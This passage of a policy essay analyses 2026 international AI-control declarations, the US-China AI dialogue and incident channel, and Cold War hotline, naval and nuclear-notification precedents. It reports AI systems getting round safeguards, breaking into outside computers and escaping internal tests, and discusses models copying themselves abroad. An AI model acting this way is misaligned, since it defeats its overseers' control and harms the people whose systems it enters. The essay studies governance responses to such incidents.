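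The signatories cited systems that had recently got round safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers. Such incidents seem to have done more than four summits to put control of AI back at the centre of an international text. None of the four countries that hosted those summits was an original signatory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

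France gathered its own coalition at a meeting in Paris on 9 November. Around 50 people took part, many by video, and agreed on a declaration that explicitly covers loss of control. Six governments signed at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version, like Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification.

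The companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promised mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is relevant to the July incident, which happened in internal tests. However, OpenAI had kept testing despite its own security alerts, so a shutdown mechanism would have helped only if someone had decided to use it.

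Other passages are softer. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for co-operation on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

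| Text | United States | China | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Joint study of risks, including catastrophic ones |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, and more testing institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary co-operation to spread AI's benefits |
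| G20 ministers, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Research, adoption, and new rules only for novel problems |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Compulsory testing and perhaps an international institution |
| Paris, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Common evaluations, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms |

Nothing in the texts that both the United States and China accepted would be difficult for a developer to do, and neither country signed the two most demanding texts. This fits Aumann's objection that a promise reveals little about what a state will do if the state gives up nothing by making it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) describes the two countries moving further apart in mid-2026, although they began a bilateral dialogue in September, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

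Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when the country takes over the G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the presidency could secure safeguards against loss of control, but only if the United States and China support them.

### Trade fairs or foundations?

Critics complain that the summits turned into trade fairs. Their titles went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", France used its 2025 summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI, and the New Delhi summit included an exhibition. *the new ai world order emerges in paris* (2025), an account of the French summit, concluded that the major powers were diverging from each other and from the summits' original mission. If a summit mainly helps governments attract investment, it could speed up the race that the Bletchley summit was meant to make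 safer.

Defenders reply that the summits left behind testing institutes and a shared scientific record, both of which continued even as the speeches changed. They have a good point, but they give the summits too much credit. Britain's institute grew out of a task force that the government had set up months before Bletchley, so it would probably have existed without the summit. The summits contributed more to the scientific report and the international network, since each needed several governments to agree at the same time.

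The safety frameworks are a mixed case. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted theirs when companies made their promises in Seoul, although Google published its own only four days before the summit and may have had the summit in mind. If 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework by November 2025, up to nine wrote their first one after promising to. That is a visible change, although some may have acted because European rules were about to require something similar.

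Later laws could also build on this change. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in its reporting requirements. It is easier for legislators to require a document that a dozen companies already publish than to invent one, and harder for companies to claim that the requirement is impossible to meet. In this case, an easy first step seems to have prepared the way for a stronger one. However, the laws mostly leave the frameworks' contents as they are, and requiring a company to publish a vague threshold does not make it clearer.

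## Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China signed neither of the two most demanding international texts of 2026, but they have started to talk directly about AI. This is their second attempt at such talks, and the first produced one meeting of officials and one statement by their presidents.

### Geneva and Lima

The two governments decided in November 2023 that they needed formal talks, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024).

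The two governments may have wanted different things from the talks. Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks, whereas Beijing treated the talks much like earlier ones on climate, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the overall relationship. On that view, the meeting itself was a gain for Beijing.

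In August 2024 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time that the Chinese account of the meeting indicated a second round of talks on AI, but no second round took place under Biden.

The presidents achieved more in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the new talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was a statement of principle with no means of checking compliance, and it left open how far AI may advise the person who decides. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and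 wants the two sides to look for red lines that both can accept. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the whole effort modest.

The Geneva channel disappeared when Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, as did the State Department post that had helped to lead it. Asia Society blames the loss of the channel mainly on how the American side had staffed it.

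### Starting again

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first mentioned it, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Relations between the two countries were strained. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent American sanctions on Chinese firms and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

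Two months later, the governments had announced few details. In early September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Less than two weeks later, he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations that included the first AI exchange. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

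China's commerce ministry placed the exchange within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is practical because Bessent and He meet often and report to their presidents. But it puts economic officials in charge of a subject that requires an understanding of how AI models fail. It also ties AI to tariffs. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and a dispute over soybeans, for example, could interrupt talks about AI models escaping human control.

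### One agreement in two versions

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two passages on AI, which are nearly identical.

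| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

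Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly harmless, but researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system much smarter than people, which nobody has built. An official who read the American term that way might conclude that the channel did not cover an ordinary model that had broken into a hospital network. A written definition of an incident would prevent this confusion.

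The texts agree on the substance. Each government told its own public that it had accepted a dialogue and an incident channel. This is better evidence of an agreement than a claim by one side, and neither government can easily deny it later.

The leaders' remarks were further apart than their texts. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI that is always under human control. Xi also said that the two countries had even more reasons to co-operate on AI than to compete, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

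Xi gave up nothing by taking his position, although it sounds safer. China had just declined to sign a call by 20 governments for compulsory testing, and "human control" commits a state to little until someone specifies who controls what.

### Bessent's agenda

On 10 November Bessent told a New York audience what he expected the talks to cover. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) gives three subjects:

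- good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models before release
- ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology
- a direct channel through which either country can promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models

Testing is probably the most valuable subject for preventing loss of control, because it deals with models before they escape. Talks on testing would also begin to fill a gap, since China does not belong to the international network of government testing institutes. But test methods show what a government worries about and what it can detect, so each side has a reason to share only its less revealing methods.

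Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the speech, mentioned shared risks and preventing misunderstandings. It left out all three subjects and changed Bessent's "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence". What a news agency chooses to report is weak evidence about its government's plans, but it does mean the detailed agenda came from the American side.

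### Shenzhen, and an agreement only one side described

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and co-ordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump told the wider summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that its harmful elements needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

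Bessent was more definite on television the next day, when he said it was very important that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

In the interview, he first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later of not launching a major operation without a human being involved. If a general approved an attack and a drone then selected its own targets, the drone would break the first version of the agreement but comply with the last, because a person launched the operation. Armies are much more likely to want drones that select their own targets than to let a machine start a war, so the loosest version might restrict very little.

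Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention any agreement on military AI, so a Chinese general who read only that account would not learn of one. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, although the ministry recorded Trump calling for co-operation on "super intelligence". The omission does not prove Bessent wrong. Governments choose what to include in such summaries, and Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Russia's Vladimir Putin around the same time, promising a dialogue on nuclear risk. But in September both governments had published their AI agreements in almost the same words.

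It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Officials had not yet held it on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government seems to have announced it since. Brookings planned a public discussion of the dialogue and the channel for 23 November (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026), but that does not show that officials had met.

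The governments may have met without announcing it, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as a meeting of the dialogue. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but a few minutes' talk between presidents cannot replace a meeting where specialists compare tests. If the specialists did not meet, the new dialogue has missed its first deadline, much as the old one never reached its second round.

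### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two countries have agreed on. Commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline, but a line between two presidents is of little use unless they know when to use it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a fuller design in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and jointly review each incident afterwards.

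If an American model escaped from a company's test and disrupted the computers of a Chinese port, the company would have to notice and tell its own government. An official in Washington would then need a threshold for deciding whether the incident was serious enough to report to China. Too low a threshold would fill the channel with trivial alerts that officials would stop reading, while too high a threshold would delay the warning until after the port's owners had blamed the American military.

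The official next needs a counterpart in Beijing who is awake, has the authority to act and can reach the port. A standard message format would save time, because both governments could prepare translations in advance and train staff to recognise key details, such as which systems are under attack and how to block the attacker. If each side had a duty to reply, even just to confirm receipt, Washington would know that someone had read the message. Without that duty, the Americans could not tell whether Beijing had missed the message or chosen not to answer.

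Finally, the sender needs a way to protect its secrets. A useful warning may reveal a weakness in a company's security or a model's new ability to attack computers, and the recipient could exploit either. The two governments could limit an alert to what the victim needs to defend itself and agree not to use the information for anything else, though such a promise would be hard to check.

| What the channel needs | What the governments have made public |
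|---|---|
| A threshold for alerts | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents, and the United States proposed to cover threats to national security. Neither term has a published definition |
| Staffed contacts | Neither the offices nor the people |
| A format for messages | Nothing |
| A duty to reply | Nothing, and no account of what happens after an alert |
| Protection for secrets | Nothing |

The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel and what kinds of notification each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that the threshold was still unclear and that there was no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials may have settled some of these points in private, and they have good reason to keep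 contact details secret. But companies need to know the threshold so they can quickly report the right incidents to their government.

### Would anyone believe the warning?

A state that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to pretend that its attack was an accident. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the Chinese government at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely, and that Washington would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents and a false one after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks.

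Out of 100 such cases, 45 would be accidents with an honest warning and 30 would be attacks with a false one. A warning should therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent (45/75).

Now suppose that a warning must come with technical evidence, such as records from the company's test, and an attacker could fake this convincingly only 10 per cent of the time. False warnings fall from 30 to 5, and the chance of an accident rises to 45/50, or 90 per cent. This is a strong reason to agree on the format early, even though test records are among the information that governments and companies most want to protect.

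A more credible channel could, however, make an undiscovered accident look more like an attack, unless each country also improves monitoring at home and gets companies to report quickly. In the second example, 5 accidents and 45 attacks would produce no convincing warning. If Beijing hears nothing, it should therefore put the chance of an accident at only 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if no channel existed. But Washington might be silent because its own companies had missed the accident. Anthropic's earliest known break-in of 2026 went undetected for about three months.

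Even a perfect channel would not prevent the model from escaping, though it could stop an accident from turning into a war and might help the victim to shut down the affected machines.

### Scientists and former officials

Scientists from the two countries have made more specific proposals than their governments. The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the official meeting in Geneva, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, including through incident reporting.

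The governments took two more years to agree on an incident channel, and there is no good evidence that the scientists' statement led to it. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are a more obvious cause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system on 23 September, after the United States had made its proposal to China. Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and finally add the alert system. The United States and China instead began with alerts, which require no verification.

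Unofficial talks can at least help prepare for official ones. Tsinghua CISS describes them as a supplementary channel in which scholars and retired officers can keep discussing risks and crisis decisions, and build a consensus that official talks may later use. A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China dismissed a sweeping framework between the two countries as "unrealistic". She preferred narrower work, such as technical exchanges on testing, rehearsals of possible crises, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. Much of her list closely resembles the agenda Bessent gave in November.

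The *International AI Safety Report*, the shared scientific assessment that began at Bletchley, divides AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Another paper by Tsinghua CISS uses these categories to organise an agenda for the official dialogue. It recommends starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists, because the two governments' interests conflict least there. That order is sensible for building trust, but it leaves loss of control for later.

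In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together at an event on the risks of AI. A senator in the minority can hold such an event without a committee chair's consent. The event also addresses a common American argument against restraint, that nobody in China shares the worry about these risks. Chinese scientists describing their own concerns are more persuasive than an American vouching for them. But their appearance shows at most that the Chinese government tolerates the discussion.

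### What the two sides gain

Supporters say that talks give Washington information about Chinese AI that it would not otherwise have. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who argued that conversation shows where China is going and how well it is doing. She added that it helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read such remarks too, and if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will say less about the failures that a safety dialogue most needs to discuss.

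The risk of misreading is a reason to talk even if neither side is open about its technology. Tsinghua CISS warns that deep mistrust could lead a government to mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and American officials also want to prevent misunderstandings. Both countries gain from the same message in such a case, provided it is true and the other side believes it. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit mattered for a similar reason, because although it produced no major breakthrough, it set up working groups that could keep disputes from growing.

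Sceptics fear that talks give China time to build its own chips and catch up, and that an American government that wants to protect the talks may hesitate to stop it. The record so far gives this fear little support. Looser controls on advanced chips were among Xi's main requests in September, but on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence.

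The tighter controls may also convince Beijing that Washington intends to win the race, and a state that expects its rival to race has little reason to hold back, even in a trust dilemma. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not be used to deny technology to others. Washington could reply that it has every right to compete while co-operating on accidents, as Bessent did when he insisted that the rule on military AI had nothing to do with competition. The two policies are compatible, but pursuing both makes each side's reassurances harder for the other to believe.

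Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff first tried to fight off OpenAI's agents in the July incident with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the staff's efforts, he said, so they turned to an open model from China. Defenders in both countries may need each other's tools in the next emergency, and a channel limited to warnings would not provide them.

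People also disagree about what the talks are for. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the former Biden official Chris McGuire wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, would settle for a way to manage crises, with red lines in areas such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. Even that is too ambitious for the next phase, according to the Brookings article.

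The dialogue has achieved nothing by McGuire's standard, and is unlikely to soon because Trump opposes new guardrails. His opposition also means the talks are probably not displacing stronger measures, since neither government was about to accept limits. Triolo's standard is more useful for judging the next few months. A shared definition of a serious incident would not require a treaty or a slowdown, and the two governments could announce one when Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who expects the two sides to pick easier subjects first, such as farm trade.

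## Hotlines, notification rules and framework treaties before AI

The American and Chinese governments have not yet published a threshold, contacts or a message format for their AI incident channel. Rival governments have had to settle such details before, for nuclear crises, encounters between warships and radioactive leaks. Most of those arrangements were cheap and did not limit any country's weapons or industry, so their record is a reasonable test of what such steps can achieve.

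### A line between Moscow and Washington

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the first hotline to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, a professor, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, proposed a direct link between the American president and the Soviet premier. Leaders on both sides were interested, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 showed how badly they needed to communicate quickly. The two countries signed an agreement in June 1963. The designers chose a teleprinter over a telephone because they feared live conversation would lead to outbursts, hasty decisions and mistranslations.

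The United States sent a test message over the hotline on 30 August 1963, and operators then tested the line every day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the first substantive message to 5 June 1967, almost four years later, when Israel had just gone to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, and Johnson later told Kosygin that the line had helped to ease the situation.

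Simon and Simon only partly agree with him. Neither side used the line for more than three weeks before the war, while Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers and closed a strait to Israel. A message might have done the most good during those weeks. Simon and Simon also suspect that the Soviet leaders had drafted Kosygin's first message in advance to buy time, because it was so vague.

The line worked better on questions of fact. Soviet media had reported that American aircraft were taking part in the attack on Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed Johnson's account, and Soviet media dropped the charge. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin at once, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt.

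Johnson's denial was persuasive because Soviet sailors could see where his fleet was. Chinese officials cannot observe an American company's servers in the same way, so they would find it much harder to check a claim that a model had escaped by accident.

On 10 June Kosygin sent an ultimatum over the hotline. He wrote that the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson made no counter-threat and replied that Israel was about to stop, which it did. Simon and Simon give most of the credit for this outcome to level-headed Americans rather than to the hotline.

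They also found that the leaders' messages travelled faster than everyone else's. The Soviet ambassador to the UN asked Moscow for instructions on the first night, after the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had gone to bed. A KGB officer had orders to find out how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but his lunch with an American official came too late to matter. An AI alert could fail similarly if it reached Beijing in seconds but staff at the port under attack didn't hear about it until the next morning.

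Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. Nobody knows whether any of them would have ended in war without it.

### Warships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and some crews bumped the other side's ships or pretended to attack them. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet bomber flew close to an American aircraft carrier several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew. The Soviet Union didn't accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

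Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out the rules of the U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Ships must keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and they may not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other ship's bridge. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way. A government that insists on a precise definition of every AI incident might likewise end up with no agreement.

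Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, though relations between the two countries were improving in those years anyway. These figures are hard to reconcile with a book review from the Naval Historical Foundation (2018), which mentions a list of over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with the Chinese navy. At 40 a year, the Soviet incidents alone would have passed 300 by about 1980. Either incidents fell much further after the first two years, or the two counts define an incident differently.

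The Yom Kippur War of 1973 also suggests that the agreement helped. The United States and the Soviet Union supported opposite sides, and nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, but Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (IncSea) provides for a yearly meeting at which the two navies discuss their complaints. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the Americans nearly postponed the May 1980 meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*. A legal adviser argued that the yearly meeting was the place to seek redress for such violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme, and their hosts kept pointing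 out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". He was hardly a neutral judge, but he described changes in conduct on both sides. The Soviets stopped a pattern of harassment after the Americans complained, and the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. The American and Russian navies were still meeting in July 2019, five years after Russia seized Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

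However, Yuan Zhang, a historian writing for the Wilson Center, argues that the agreement did not reduce tension between the two countries and only changed the form of their confrontation. His view has some support, since ships collided again in the Black Sea in 1988 and a Russian jet flew within 200 yards of an American destroyer in 2017. But the agreement was meant to prevent accidents, and it could do that without ending the rivalry.

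This is probably the most encouraging precedent for a US-China dialogue on AI. Its main advantage was that the specialists who ran it, naval officers on both sides, understood the danger and could give orders to the crews that caused it. In contrast, economic officials run the AI dialogue, and companies own most of the systems that might escape.

Pedrozo raised a similar objection to making the same kind of agreement with China. Between 2005 and 2009, most Chinese harassment of American ships came from civilian agencies, and fishing boats and cargo ships also took part, so rules for navies would not have covered this harassment. He added that Washington and Moscow had both wanted free movement at sea, whereas China disputed the American right to survey and spy near its coast.

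### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998. It borrowed many of the 1972 provisions, including yearly consultations, but left out the signalling system, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the American plane landed on Hainan island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* that the foreign ministry was not taking his calls and contacted him only at about nine on the evening of the collision. The Los Angeles Times (2001) attributed the delay partly to the Chinese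 bureaucracy essentially closing on Sundays. President George W. Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach his counterpart, Jiang Zemin, according to his former adviser Michael Green in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

The United States and China agreed on a military hotline in 2008. Either government can use it to request a call, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that the U.S. military tried the hotline in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. "No one answered. It just rang," said Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser. Officials from the two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later.

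In February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked China for a call. China received the request and refused it, though news reports often describe the call as unanswered. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

The equipment worked. David Sedney, who had negotiated the system, told reporters that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans who called with holiday greetings, but that when the subject was sensitive, they promised to call back and never did. A successful test of the AI channel would therefore be weak evidence that anybody will respond in a real emergency.

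One common explanation is that Chinese leaders decide slowly and as a group, and do not let generals talk on their own authority. This can't fully explain it, because the Soviet Politburo also decided as a group, and Kosygin still sent his first message about six hours after the 1967 war began. Green has a more convincing explanation. He thinks Beijing wants the United States to feel nervous about patrolling near China, so a hotline that makes patrols safer works against that aim. Chinese leaders also suspect that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its own provocations.

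Soviet and American leaders, by contrast, had been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and each side trusted the other enough to pass on sensitive information. Even in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, the White House told the Kremlin in advance that President Joe Biden would visit Kyiv.

If Green is right, Beijing is more likely to answer an AI alert than it was to answer Austin's call. It lost little by ignoring an American who wanted to explain a shootdown, but it would need to know at once if an American model was inside a Chinese port's computers. Chinese warnings to Washington may be less reliable. Victor Cha, an Asia specialist at a Washington think tank, said that nobody in the Chinese military wants to report bad news to the leadership. If the same is true of companies and ministries, Beijing may learn that a Chinese model has escaped too late to warn Washington.

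### Reporting a nuclear accident

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October. They could move fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before.

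The convention specifies most of what the AI channel leaves open. A state must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. It must "forthwith" tell the agency and the states at risk what happened, when and where. It must also send other listed details, such as the likely cause and the weather. The convention requires contact points available around the clock and lets a state mark some information as confidential. The reporting state must also answer follow-up questions, as far as it reasonably can.

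The trigger for notification is the weak part, because it sets no numerical threshold for "significance". The state that had the accident therefore makes the first judgement, and it may have good reason to play the accident down. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily.

Japan began informing the agency on the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, which the whole world could follow on television. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government has ever reported an accident that would explain it. Scientists traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could argue that the convention did not require it to report an accident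 even if there was one.

Foreign instruments revealed both the Chernobyl and the ruthenium leaks without help from Moscow. A government that expects its neighbours to find out anyway has less to lose by reporting first. An escaped AI model releases nothing into the air for neighbours to detect. The victim may notice a break-in, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but may not know that a model was responsible or whose model it was. A rule based on the nuclear convention would therefore depend much more on honest and competent monitoring inside the AI company. It would also need a different trigger, because a model can copy itself abroad before it has harmed anybody.

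### Ozone and climate

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was a framework agreement on the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Its members promised to co-operate on research and exchange information. Negotiators could not agree on limits for CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, but they passed a resolution to keep negotiating and, if possible, to finish a protocol with limits by 1987.

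They met that date with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which committed rich countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments phased the chemicals out. The International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* notes that every country has ratified the protocol. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes the ozone layer as the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore by acting together.

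The 1992 climate convention followed the same plan with much worse results. It asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels but did not bind them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits for rich countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target. By 2023 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were roughly two-thirds higher than in 1992. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. Emissions kept rising after that too, according to an article on illuminem, an opinion platform.

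| | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Almost every business and household | A few frontier developers, which depend on a few chip makers |
| Substitutes | Ready within years | Expensive for decades | None with the same commercial or military value |
| Trade penalties | A ban on trading the chemicals with non-members | None | None by agreement |
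| What instruments can measure | The ozone layer and the chemicals in the air | Temperature and greenhouse gases | Performance on tests, which may miss dangerous abilities |
| From framework to first binding limits | Two years | Five years, for rich countries only | No framework yet |

Few companies made CFCs, so governments could bargain with them, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont and its competitors could sell the replacements, so they could survive a ban. Fossil fuel companies had no comparable product to switch to, and their customers included everyone who heated a house or drove a car.

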